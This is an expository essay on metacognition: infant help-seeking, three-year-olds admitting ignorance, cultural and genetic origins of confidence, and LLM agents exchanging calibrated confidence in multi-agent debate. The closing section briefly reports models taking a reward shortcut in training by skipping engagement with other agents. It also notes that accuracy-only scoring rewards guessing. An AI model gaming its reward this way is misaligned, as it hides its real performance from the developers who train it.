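Human infants communicate uncertainty long before they can say "I'm not sure." Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, studied 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and after a delay of 3 to 12 seconds the infant pointed to a box. On some trials, the experimenter hid the toy behind a curtain, so the infant could only guess. Half of the infants had learned during training that their parent would push the correct box forward if they looked at the parent. The other half did not have this option.

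Infants who could ask for help were right 66% of the time when they pointed, compared with 56% for infants who couldn't ask (p = 0.03). Among infants who used the option in both kinds of trial, requests were more common when they hadn't seen where the toy went. Requests also became more common as the delay grew longer. Fourteen of the 40 infants with the option never used it, and their accuracy was also 56%.

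The two groups pointed correctly on about the same share of all trials, but the group with the option to ask for help made fewer errors. Goupil and colleagues take this as evidence that infants asked for help specifically to avoid mistakes, since greater motivation should have increased the number of correct answers. But an infant who has forgotten where the toy is will still guess correctly half the time, so asking for help on those trials should remove as many correct answers as wrong ones. The infants may have sensed when they were misremembering, or they may have asked for help when they had forgotten and been more motivated on the other trials. The link between requests for help and difficulty is better evidence that they were tracking their own uncertainty.

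Trial-and-error learning is a less likely explanation here than in animal experiments, because each infant had at most ten test trials and requests didn't become more common during the session. Infants without the option sometimes looked at their parents too, but no more often on difficult trials. The sample was fairly selective, since the researchers excluded another 51 infants, 21 of them because they didn't point to a box during training.

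Whether these requests for help count as explicit metacognition depends on the definition. Goupil and colleagues argue that infants must be conscious of their uncertainty to communicate it. But asking for help also resembles a monkey's choice to skip a test, because both replace a risky choice with a safe reward. The infants had to learn that they could ask, and the study didn't test whether asking depended on working memory. The ants' signals also vary with reliability, which is a reason for caution about inferring consciousness from such signals.

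Even younger children seem to choose whom to ask. *I don't know but I know who to ask* found that 12-month-olds turned to the better-informed of two adults only when they needed information. In everyday life, toddlers in *Growing Communicators* started an interaction to get information or help about five times an hour, which was just over 8% of all their interactions.

Goupil and colleagues suggest that explicit metacognition is useful for learning from others as well as for cooperation. This would still be a social function, but it differs from pooling judgments because only one person is unsure and the other already knows the answer. Exaggeration is also much less of a problem. A child who pretends to know where a toy is hidden loses an adult's help, so the child is better off being honest even if the adult never checks. Honest admissions of ignorance might therefore have evolved more easily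 than honest claims to be sure.

### Do three-year-olds need a partner to admit that they don't know?

If explicit metacognition is primarily for communication, children might show it first when someone needs their advice. Meyer and colleagues tested this with a problem that children find surprisingly hard. If an experimenter hides something and gives no clue to what it is, young children readily say they don't know. But if they know it is one of three toys, they often claim to know which one. In many earlier studies, they did so until about age six.

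In the new version, an experimenter hid one of three toy animals in a three-sided box and left the room. A second adult, who had to identify the animal to win a sticker, asked the child, "Do you know which animal it is?" The child sat at either a clear window or one too blurry to see the animal through. In a later study, the researchers replaced the blurry window with an opaque side. In another, there was no second adult, and the experimenter who had hidden the animal asked the question. The table shows how often three-year-olds explicitly said that they didn't know.

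| Who asked, and what the child faced when she couldn't see the animal | Children | Said they didn't know when they couldn't see it | Said they didn't know when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner who needed help, blurry window | 32 | 81% | 2% |
| Partner who needed help, opaque side | 32 | 63% | 3% |
| Experimenter who knew the answer, opaque side | 33 | 45% | 5% |

These figures show that three-year-olds can make explicit metacognitive judgments. The children didn't say "I don't know" to everything, and most weren't changing their answers because the adult had repeated the question. With a partner, about 90% of their correct admissions came in response to the first question, compared with about 70% without one.

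The evidence that the partner made the difference is much weaker. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because only the social setting changed. The gap is 18 percentage points, but when Meyer and colleagues compared how much the child's knowledge affected answers in the two studies, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). If each child tends to give the same answer on both trials, the standard error of the gap is about 12 points. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size would have required roughly 115 children in each group.

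Much of the improvement over earlier research appeared even without a partner. In two previous studies with non-social tasks, three-year-olds admitted ignorance only 22% of the time, and three- and four-year-olds together only 30%. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the three-sided box may have helped by making the difference between knowing and not knowing more obvious. Their "non-social" version also involved a conversation with an adult, so it may not have been truly solitary.

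A partner could also make the task easier for reasons unrelated to what metacognition is for. A child may take it as an invitation to guess when an adult who has just hidden a toy asks what it is, whereas a partner who needs the answer is asking a sincere question. Children also learned before the social version that it was fine to admit they didn't know. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could ask a sincere question without any joint task, or set a joint task in which the child's answer doesn't matter to the partner. Meyer and colleagues likewise suggest testing cooperation, coordination and communication separately.

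The five-year-olds admitted ignorance to the partner on only 61% of the blurry-window trials, less often than the three-year-olds. This is hard to explain if the social setting simply reveals an ability that grows steadily with age.

A 2016 study by Sunae Kim and colleagues, which Meyer and colleagues describe, separates communicating from reporting more clearly. Three- and four-year-olds could choose whether to tell another person what was in a box. When they had only partial knowledge, they were less likely to offer an answer and made more gestures of uncertainty. But when the experimenter asked them whether they knew what was in the box, they claimed that they did. Like the ants, the children seem to have adjusted what they communicated to their own reliability without being able to report it.

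Even if children did clearly better on the social task, that wouldn't establish what explicit metacognition evolved for. Children can learn to use an ability in one setting before another for reasons unrelated to which use evolved first. Carruthers likewise thinks that evidence from child development can't settle his dispute about self-knowledge. However, a social advantage at age three would make it less plausible that children start with private reflection and add sharing later.

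### Words and working memory in adults

Experiments with adults have tested parts of Shea and colleagues' most distinctive prediction, that pairs need to exchange confidence in words more than they need to describe the task. Bahrami and colleagues came close to testing one half of it with pairs who had only the marker, which let them share their confidence but not describe the patches. Their gain was less clear than that of pairs who only talked, but they did not do significantly worse than pairs who used the marker and talked, so it is unclear how much they lost by not describing the patches.

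The other half would require partners to describe the patches without revealing how sure they were. Pezzulo and colleagues' pairs with linked handles benefited without using words. That result fits poorly with a prediction about language, and it leaves open whether implicit signals were enough.

Adding a second demanding task should help answer this question, because it is predicted to disrupt explicit metacognition more than implicit metacognition. But if the second task also made the patches harder to see, the pair would do worse whatever happened to their confidence. The second task should therefore come after each partner has made a private choice, while they are working out how sure they are and what to say.

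In models of joint decisions, two equally sensitive partners who share confidence perfectly have a joint slope 1.41 times their own. If load made their reports completely uninformative, they could do no better than toss a coin when they disagreed, and the joint slope would fall to match their own. If the trials evenly covered a wide range of difficulty, the pair would then make about 41% more errors, although each partner was as accurate as before. If load harmed the joint decisions of pairs using the linked handles just as much, those pairs were probably relying on explicit metacognition too, but if it did no harm, implicit signals may have been enough.

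Existing evidence on load is less direct. The finding that people under load rely on a single summary is about which cues they use, not how well they decide together. Rating their confidence may have distracted some of Bahrami and colleagues' pairs from their discussion, but the study didn't test the effect of load. Meyer and colleagues' blurry window may have reduced the load on children's working memory by reminding them that they couldn't see the animal. Three-year-olds admitted ignorance less often in a study without this reminder, but the difference between the two studies wasn't significant (p = 0.10).

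If load impaired the confidence ratings of people working alone, that would support the idea that such ratings depend on working memory. It wouldn't favour the social hypothesis over the solitary one, since a student deciding what to revise would also need working memory. The predicted link between general intelligence and joint performance wouldn't distinguish the two hypotheses either. Better evidence for the social hypothesis would be the common format for confidence that Shea and colleagues ask about. But confidence matching shows that people often have to adjust their scales to each other, which suggests that they don't start with a common one.

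## Was explicit metacognition shaped by genes or by culture?

A child may inherit the ability to say how sure she is, work it out alone or learn it from other people. Heyes and colleagues, including Shea and Frith, argue that learning from other people matters most, a view they call the cultural origins hypothesis. They compare this to learning to read. Teachers build a brain system for reading in each child from abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as recognizing small objects.

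Heyes and colleagues accept that infants may inherit a capacity for implicit metacognition. They think children then learn from others to discriminate, interpret and broadcast metacognitive feelings.

**Discrimination** means telling these feelings apart from each other and from other feelings. Someone who glimpses a bear in poor light should not mistake her fear for doubt about what she saw. People do mix up such signals. In experiments, a briefly flashed disgusted face slightly changed people's confidence in an unrelated perceptual task. Heyes and colleagues suggest that peek-a-boo helps children learn to tell such feelings apart. The child is certain of the adult's face when it is visible and uncertain when it is hidden, but both changes surprise her. Because the adult says "now you see me" when the face appears and "now you don't" when it disappears, the words match the child's certainty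 rather than her surprise.

**Interpretation** means working out what a feeling implies. For example, children preparing for multiple-choice tests learn to reread a question that seems easy, in case it is a trap.

**Broadcasting** means expressing the feeling so that others understand it. People from the same culture generally agree that "certain" is stronger than "sure", even if they attach different probabilities to the two words.

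Broadcasting is the least controversial of these, because people have to learn words like "sure". Heyes and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse learning to express confidence with learning to judge one's own accuracy. When women report less confidence than men, for instance, they may feel just as sure but follow different conventions for expressing it.

### Learned from others, or also improved by selection?

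Heyes and colleagues make two claims, the more modest of which is that people acquire these skills by cultural learning. In cultural learning, the learner ends up knowing something similar to what the teacher knows because the teacher knows it, whether or not the teacher intends to teach.

The stronger claim is that cultural selection made the skills useful. Suppose some parents ask "Are you sure, or are you guessing?" and others don't. If children who hear the question become better partners, more people may copy their parents, and the habit can spread even if nobody knows why it works. Heyes and colleagues admit that this claim has less evidence, partly because hardly anyone has looked for it. They expect it to hold because people benefit when their partners' confidence is accurate, so a skilled person gains by teaching partners the skill.

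They propose an experiment that would test whether the skill itself can pass from one person to another. Researchers would train people to judge their accuracy on a perceptual task, then have them work with untrained partners on a memory task. If the partners' metacognitive sensitivity improved, they would have learned more than imitation of the trained people's behavior on the first task.

### What training can change

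People can learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false, and Heyes and colleagues describe a similar result for memory. People normally take ease of processing as a sign that they have seen something before. After a period in which new items were easy to process and familiar ones were hard, they began to take ease as a sign that an item was new.

Heyes and colleagues count this as cultural learning because an experimenter arranged the pattern. But a person living alone could learn the same thing if her surroundings happened to have that pattern. These experiments show that experience can change what a feeling of ease means to someone, but not whether people usually learn its meaning from each other.

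Feedback on confidence might teach a more general skill. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019), people judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Over eight sessions of 270 trials each, 29 people earned points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, while a control group of 32 earned points for their perceptual performance. Everyone also took a memory test, without feedback, before and after the training.

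The trained group's calibration score rose while the control group's fell (p < 0.001 for the difference), and the rise was about as large for memory as for brightness. But this score combines metacognitive bias and sensitivity, so people can raise it without learning which of their answers are wrong. The score was 1 minus the Brier score, with the four ratings treated as probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Someone who is right 75% of the time and always chooses 2 scores 0.64 on average. If she always chooses 3 instead, she scores 0.81. Accuracy was close to 75% in most of the tasks, so switching from 2 to 3 would have raised her memory score as well.

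Carpenter and colleagues therefore also measured metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity adjusted for performance on the task. It rose in the trained group but not in the control group, a significant difference (p = 0.011). Their simulations suggested that higher confidence ratings alone would not have caused the rise. However, they could not tell from the data whether the gain in efficiency carried over to memory.

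Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, doubt that the training worked. In the original experiment, participants received no reward for their ratings in the opening session. At first they probably used "1" to mean a guess, whereas the training rewarded them as if "1" meant they were certainly wrong. Confidence jumped within the first few trials of training. The change in efficiency from the first to the last training session did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.49).

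Rouy and colleagues then repeated the training with rewards in every session and a scale from 50% to 100%. They found moderate evidence that the training had no effect. But they tested only 18 people, because they had decided to stop once the evidence reached a set strength, and it did so at the first check. They also used Carpenter and colleagues' control group for comparison instead of recruiting a new one. *Cognitive training increases sensitivity to internal uncertainty during decision-making* reports a benefit from three sessions of a different kind of training, with 34 people in each of two groups.

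Even if feedback improves metacognition, points from a computer are an odd example of cultural learning, because no skilled person is passing on knowledge. Heyes and colleagues give better examples. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to training in mindfulness meditation or to advice on nutrition. The meditation group later showed greater metacognitive sensitivity in a memory test. Buddhists have taught and modified such practices for more than 2,500 years. In American and European schools, pupils learned more from texts and in mathematics after teachers taught them to question themselves and to interpret a feeling of difficulty.

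### Differences between cultures

If people learn metacognition from those around them, it should vary between societies. In 2020, most of the evidence was about bias. In a 1998 study that Heyes and colleagues cite, students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand expressed more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. This could reflect manners as much as private judgment, although Heyes and colleagues think, based on brain imaging, that manners don't fully explain it. They knew of no comparable research on sensitivity.

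Even for bias, East Asians are not consistently less confident. *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures* compared Chinese and Israeli undergraduates with members of the public in Europe and North America on a problem-solving task. The Chinese group was the most confident, and its higher success rate justified that confidence. In *Metacognitive monitoring in test taking situations* (2020), American students overestimated their overall performance and Emirati students underestimated theirs, but in all three cultures studied, confidence in individual answers was a good guide to accuracy.

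*Isolating cultural contributions to metacognition* looks more directly at how well people evaluate their own decisions. It compares students in Beijing and London who were similar in income, demographics and general intelligence. The Chinese students evaluated their perceptual decisions better, apparently because they processed more information after making an error.

A similar difference may appear before school age. Kim, Senju and colleagues (2021) found in *Memory monitoring and control in Japanese and German preschoolers* that children's confidence tracked their accuracy in both countries, but that Japanese children's sorting of their answers tracked accuracy more closely. One possible reason is that teachers in Japan draw attention to individual pupils' errors, while teachers in Germany tend to avoid discussing them.

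These comparisons fit the modest claim better than earlier work did, because they measure more than how confident people sound. But students in Beijing and London differ in many ways that matching can't remove. The Chinese students may have taken more tests and practised checking their answers alone. Heyes and colleagues argue that such differences in metacognition arose too quickly for genetic selection, so cultural selection is a plausible cause. Yet schools that happen to differ could produce these differences without cultural selection. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to show that better ways of judging one's own accuracy attracted more learners.

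### What can 105 pairs of twins show?

Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genetic variation between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up in the same home. If genes affect an ability, identical twins should be more alike in that ability than fraternal twins, but if only the shared home matters, both kinds should be equally alike.

In 2024, Shaohan Jiang, Xiaohong Wan and colleagues published a study of this kind in *Cell Reports*. According to Medical Xpress's *Environment may influence metacognitive abilities more than genetics* (2024), they tested 57 identical and 48 fraternal pairs of adults from the Beijing Twin Study. Dolan (2024), in *Metacognitive abilities may be more influenced by environment than genetics*, gives 65 and 55 pairs, which may be the numbers before some pairs were excluded. The twins judged which way a field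 of dots was moving and rated their confidence. They also estimated another person's confidence from how long that person took to respond.

According to the twin study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Environment Shapes Emotional Cognitive Abilities More Than Genes*, differences in performance on the tasks themselves were mainly genetic. The shared environment had a stronger influence on metacognition and on judging the other person. Twins' results were also related to their parents' education and income.

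The simplest estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that genes account for, is twice the gap between the two correlations:

heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

If genes accounted for 40% of the differences in metacognitive sensitivity and the shared home for none, the correlations should be 0.4 for identical twins and 0.2 for fraternal twins. With 57 identical and 48 fraternal pairs, the standard error of the difference between these correlations is about 0.18, almost as large as the difference itself. In about 13% of such studies, fraternal twins would look at least as alike as identical twins, and the researchers would find no sign of genetic influence.

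A sample this size is better at excluding a strong genetic influence. If the true correlations were 0.66 and 0.32, the gap would vanish in only about 1% of such samples. But this assumes that the test measures the ability well. If half of the variation in people's scores were measurement noise, an ability that was 80% heritable would also produce correlations of 0.4 and 0.2. Dolan notes that the effects and statistical power were modest. The sample was large enough to detect a genetic influence on the same people's task performance, but performance may have been easier to measure precisely than metacognition.

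Twin studies of a related ability, understanding other people's minds, show why a larger sample matters. *Nature, Nurture, and Individual Differences in Early Understanding of Mind* tested 119 pairs of three-year-old twins and estimated the ability's heritability at 67%. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize* reports that a later study of 1,116 pairs of five-year-olds estimated it at 15%. The children's ages may explain some of this difference, but an estimate from about a hundred pairs can easily be far off.

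Any influence of the shared home might also come from something other than cultural learning, since twins share their diet, neighbourhood and school as well as what their parents say to them. *Exploring intergenerational links and genetic correlates of metacognitive beliefs*, in reviewing research on how parents' and children's beliefs about their own thinking are related, points out that parents who provide the home also pass on their genes. When parents provide both helpful genes and a helpful home, twin studies tend to count the overlap as an effect of the home.

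Heritability measures how much genes contribute to differences between people, so it can't show the origin of an ability that everyone has. Nearly all humans have ten fingers because of their genes, but most who have fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low. Genes could likewise be responsible for explicit metacognition in general while upbringing explains why some people are better at it. Conversely, Heyes and colleagues say that a genetic influence on metacognitive sensitivity would fit with cultural learning, since some children may inherit a tendency to pay more attention to other people and so learn more from them.

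### Learning to notice a misunderstanding

Planer's account in *Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* allows for both genes and culture to have shaped explicit metacognition. He assumes that great apes have at least a minimal ability to understand other minds. He proposes that this ability had to change substantially before our ancestors could usefully apply it to their own minds, and that conversation was probably an important reason for the change.

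Suppose Omar tells Ruth to steer towards the buoy, and she can see two. She has to notice that she hasn't understood him before she can ask "Which one?" If she nods instead, he will carry on as if she had understood. Conversation depends on people monitoring their own comprehension, asking for clarification, and signalling that they have understood. Planer argues that these abilities rest on metacognition and help explain how ape communication turned into human conversation. He thinks they are more likely to have spread through a combination of genes and cultural learning than through either alone.

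Planer agrees with Carruthers that people understand their own minds with much the same resources they use for other people's. Like Shea and colleagues, Planer gives explicit metacognition a social use, but one that comes up far more often than joint decisions about faint lights. Ruth also has little reason to exaggerate her understanding if she needs to find the right buoy. But a quick "What?" might be as automatic as a typist's pause after an error, so to explain explicit metacognition, Planer has to show that some of this monitoring needs working memory. Noticing that you haven't understood a sentence also differs from knowing how likely you are to be right about a light at sea.

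### Does culture itself depend on explicit metacognition?

Heyes and colleagues try to explain metacognition by culture, but Heyes and Shea have also suggested that explicit metacognition helps explain human culture. Dunstone and Caldwell review this idea in *Cumulative culture and explicit metacognition* (2018). In cumulative culture, skills improve as people pass them on, until they exceed what any individual could have invented. One example is preparing cycad seeds to remove invisible poisons.

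Copying alone doesn't explain this, because learners also have to decide when to copy and whom. Fish, bats and insects also follow rules for this, but Heyes argues that they do so without representing the rules. Humans can follow a rule as a cook follows a recipe, and can change it when it doesn't suit the situation. Dunstone and Caldwell list four ways that explicit metacognition, in which they include understanding other minds, might help.

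| | The learner | The person who passes on the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Understands her own knowledge | Looks for help, or experiments, when she notices that she doesn't know | Says how sure she is, so that others know how far to rely on her |
| Understands the other person's knowledge | Chooses to copy someone who knows | Explains what the learner has misunderstood |

Dunstone and Caldwell judged the evidence for these ideas to be very limited. The best evidence was about telling others how sure one is, and came from Bahrami and colleagues' study of pairs, but those partners made single decisions together and did not pass on a skill. Dunstone and Caldwell proposed testing chains of people, each learning a task from the one before. If a second demanding task stopped the chain from improving, explicit metacognition might be necessary for that improvement. They knew of no study that had tested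 whether such a task disrupts confidence reports, although the definition of explicit metacognition assumes that it does.

Together, the two ideas risk being circular. If cumulative culture requires explicit metacognition, it can't have produced explicit metacognition from nothing. Dunstone and Caldwell leave aside whether explicit metacognition is itself a product of cultural evolution. A crude ability may have come first, through genes or individual learning, and allowed people to pass on slightly better ways of judging and expressing confidence, which would then have made further improvements easier.

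### What "evolved" would mean

Even if explicit metacognition has a cultural origin, its function could still be coordination, as Shea and colleagues propose. A practice that spreads by teaching can have a selected function, just as a genetically inherited trait can. If people copied ways of judging and reporting confidence because those who used them worked together better, the function of those practices would be coordination.

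A practice spreads through cultural selection according to how many people learn it, not how many children its users have, so it can spread much faster than a gene. Suppose 10% of people have a useful way of expressing doubt, and each of them attracts 20% more learners per round of learning than someone without it. The odds that a person has the practice then grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, so it reaches 90% of people in about 24 rounds. That takes about 600 years if children learn only from their parents, at 25 years per generation, but about 24 years if people learn from colleagues once a year.

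The two kinds of selection also predict different things about children who grow up without the relevant teaching. If genes supply most of explicit metacognition, these children should still develop it, perhaps with an unusual vocabulary. If culture supplies it, they should find it hard to tell doubt from fear or to work out what a feeling of ease means, even when they are alone. Heyes and colleagues suggest a less extreme test, checking whether children develop metacognition sooner when their parents often ask questions such as "Are you sure?" during shared tasks. Parents who ask more may also pass on different genes, so randomly assigning some parents to ask more often would help.

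Cultural selection also need not favour accuracy. Drama schools and debating societies teach people to act confidently, and if listeners reward a confident manner, others will copy it whether or not confident speakers are right more often. The conditions that keep confidence reports honest, such as errors being discovered and partners meeting again, would therefore matter as much for a learned skill as for an inherited one.

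## Do language-model agents decide better when they exchange confidence?

People learn how to express confidence from each other, while large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, learn it from human writing and from later training. A language model becomes an agent when it works through a task in several steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe agents that make plans, use tools, keep a memory and communicate with other agents. In most experiments on shared confidence, each agent only answers a question, reads the other agents' answers, and answers again.

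These experiments allow a comparison that is hard to make with people, though they can't show what explicit metacognition evolved for. Shea and colleagues predict that partners will do worse if they can discuss a task but not how sure they are. Researchers can impose this condition on language models by leaving confidence out of the messages the models exchange.

### Three ways to get a confidence from a model

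The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to prompt it to end its answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, use this method and a second one, based on the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its final answer. For an answer of n tokens, they take the nth root of the product of these probabilities, so that long answers don't automatically score lower. If the answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the confidence is its square root, 0.6.

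The third way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so their answers vary. If seven out of ten answers are "Canberra", the confidence in Canberra is 70%. This method resembles Koriat's self-consistency model of human confidence and can fail in the same way, because a language model that has learned a common mistake may repeat it in all ten answers.

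In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's stated confidence with the agreement among its repeated answers to difficult questions. They measured metacognitive sensitivity as how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. Stated confidence scored 64% on this measure for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Qwen-2.5-7B, two small open-weight models. Agreement scored about 85% for both, but it requires many answers to each question.

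More recent models report confidence better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested a range of them answering alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76.0% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.7%, but both had a Brier score of 0.103. If each had reported its average accuracy every time, Claude would have scored 0.182 and Gemini 0.143. Claude's confidence improved its score by about twice as much as Gemini's did, which suggests that it better separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 0.367, worse than the 0.247 it would have scored with a constant report, so its confidence would have misled anyone who took it at face value.

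### What debate adds to a vote

Researchers usually call an exchange between agents a debate, even when the agents have no sides to defend. It goes as follows.

1. Each agent answers the question alone and gives its reasons.
2. Each agent receives the others' answers and reasons, and answers again. If the agents share confidence, every message also contains a number.
3. After one or more such rounds, the system takes a majority vote or adopts the most confident agent's answer.

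Debate often adds little when agents don't share their confidence. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of the same model answer questions from seven benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, single answers were right 72.1% of the time on average, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate and 76.9% for a majority vote without debate. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Qwen's whole gap between debate and voting came from arithmetic problems. The two methods were about level on the other six benchmarks, so even there the agents gained nothing over voting by reading each other's reasons. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, likewise found that five debate systems didn't consistently beat simpler single-agent strategies on nine benchmarks.

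Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why debate brings agents' beliefs closer together but doesn't make them more accurate on average. In their model, an agent's belief consists of a weight on each possible answer, and the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight whenever it sees an agent give that answer. Suppose each of five agents starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, which gives it a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five will answer correctly. An agent that counts all five answers, including its own, will then have average weights of 9 and 6, which is still 60%.

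Zhu and colleagues model agents that add each answer's confidence, instead of 1, to the weight they give that answer. Suppose an agent starts with weights of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then sees three right answers with 80% confidence and two wrong ones with 50%. The weights become 8.4 and 5, and the belief rises to about 63%. If all five answers came with 80% confidence, the weights would be 8.4 and 5.6, and the belief would stay at 60%. In this model, shared confidence helps only if the agents have some metacognitive sensitivity, meaning they tend to be more confident when they are right. The model doesn't include reasons, so it can't rule out that one agent convinces the others with a good argument, as people do on the Wason selection task.

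Groups of unequal models, like unequal human partners, can do worse than their best member. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini alone answered 82.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many academic subjects. A group of GPT-4o-mini and two copies of the weaker Llama-3.1-8B got 65.0% by voting and 68.0% after debating. Two copies of Llama and one of the even weaker Mistral-7B got 51.8% by voting and 43.6% after debating, while Llama alone got 55.6%. Each figure averages five runs of 100 questions, so these differences are too large to be mostly luck. However, the agents did not report their confidence, and doing so might have helped the groups work out which member to follow.

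### Does it help to show the confidence?

Lin and Hooi paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Both models answered alone, then took turns responding for two more rounds. In one condition, they exchanged only answers and reasons. In the others, each message also included a confidence score, and the more confident model's last answer counted for the pair. The researchers had first put the scores on a common scale with Platt scaling, which uses questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts a model's raw scores into probabilities of being right.

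The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks: BIGGSM (long calculations), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles), MMLU, and MATH (competition mathematics).

| Partner of GPT-4o-mini | Benchmark | Better model alone | Debate without confidence | Debate with confidence from token probabilities | Debate with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | BIGGSM | 62.8 | 62.1 | 63.2 | 65.5 |
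| Llama-3.1-70B | BIG-Bench Hard | 71.8 | 73.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MMLU | 82.0 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MATH | 60.0 | 69.3 | 71.1 | 72.5 |
| Phi-4 | BIGGSM | 76.0 | 69.3 | 74.7 | 73.0 |
| Phi-4 | BIG-Bench Hard | 71.8 | 73.8 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| Phi-4 | MMLU | 78.2 | 80.5 | 83.5 | 83.4 |
| Phi-4 | MATH | 73.0 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 78.4 |

Debate with stated confidence was more accurate than debate without it in all eight rows, by 3.6 percentage points on average. It also beat the better model alone in seven of the eight.

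The individual models' last answers improved by 3.3 points on average, so most of the gain came from models changing their answers during the debate. This is roughly what Shea and colleagues predict for people. The rest of the gain could have come from the final decision rule. Without confidence, the system tossed a coin whenever the two models still disagreed, whereas with confidence it could follow the surer one. The prompt also told the models to pay special attention to the scores and to examine low-confidence answers further, so some of the benefit may have come from that instruction rather than from the scores alone.

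The comparison with the better model alone also gives debate an advantage, because the two debating models produced six answers between them and the single model produced one. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, a vote among five answers from Llama-3.1-8B was about 10 points more accurate than a single answer. Lin and Hooi did not compare their debates with a vote among repeated answers, so we can't tell whether exchanging confidence would have been more accurate than such a vote.

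Like people, the models did better when their confidence was put on a common scale. Their raw confidence was much too high, especially on BIGGSM, where the average gap between Llama's stated confidence and its accuracy was 69 points. Debates with raw stated confidence still beat debates without confidence by 2.4 points on average, and rescaling raised the gain to 3.6 points. Rescaling made a clearer difference to token probabilities in the debates with Phi-4 on MMLU. When the models disagreed after the first exchange and one of them was right, the right one had the higher raw confidence only 27% of the time. With rescaled confidence, the figure was 58%, close to the 56% in Koriat's contrast task.

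An earlier comparison by Chen and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) reports that, in this comparison, a vote weighted by calibrated confidence did slightly better than an unweighted vote or one weighted by raw confidence.

### Rewarding models for accurate confidence

Rescaling corrects a model's reports after the fact. A developer can also change what the model gains by being overconfident.

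Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Developers who train or select models by such scores therefore reward them for always guessing and never for expressing doubt. If the test instead deducted three points for a wrong answer, a model with probability p of being right would earn p − 3(1 − p) points on average by answering, so it should answer only when p is above 75%.

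Training on human preferences may add to the problem. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, cite evidence that models' token probabilities are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but less so after further training on people's ratings of their answers. The reason may be that raters prefer confident answers, as voters and clients often do, but other features of that training could also be responsible.

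Zhu and colleagues instead trained models with a reward that depends on their reported confidence. If a model reports confidence w, its reward is proportional to log(w) when the answer is right and to log(1 − w) when it is wrong.

1. A model with probability p of being right expects a reward of p·log(w) + (1 − p)·log(1 − w).
2. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives p/w = (1 − p)/(1 − w).
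3. The best report is therefore w = p.

This rule penalizes confident errors heavily. A wrong answer loses 0.9 points at 60% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. On its own, the rule would give the best possible reward to a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, so it makes sense that the training for debate also rewarded correct answers.

In the first stage, the researchers trained the models to report their confidence. The models learned little from easy questions, because they were usually right and reported maximum confidence every time, so the researchers switched to questions the models got right about half the time. After this training, Llama gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 76% of the time, up from 64%, and Qwen did so 75% of the time, up from 58%. Accuracy barely changed.

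The second stage taught the models to use other agents' confidence in a debate. At first, the models took a shortcut by giving only a final answer without responding to the other agents. Zhu and colleagues then also rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical", which at least made the agents refer to each other.

Five copies of each model then debated for five rounds. In some debates, the five starting answers were chosen from ten candidates to be as varied as possible. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

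| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Majority vote of five, no debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate after confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate after confidence training, varied starting answers | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Debate after training without the confidence reward, varied starting answers | 74.0% | 70.0% |

Debate with confidence training beat a simple vote by 1.2 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. Llama's gains were largest on two science benchmarks not used in training, so the models hadn't just learned the style of particular tests. But the vote used untrained models, so part of the improvement may come from any training in combining answers. The last two rows give a fairer comparison, since both involve training and varied starting answers. In that comparison, the confidence reward added 2.0 points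 for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

### How sure should a pair of agents be?

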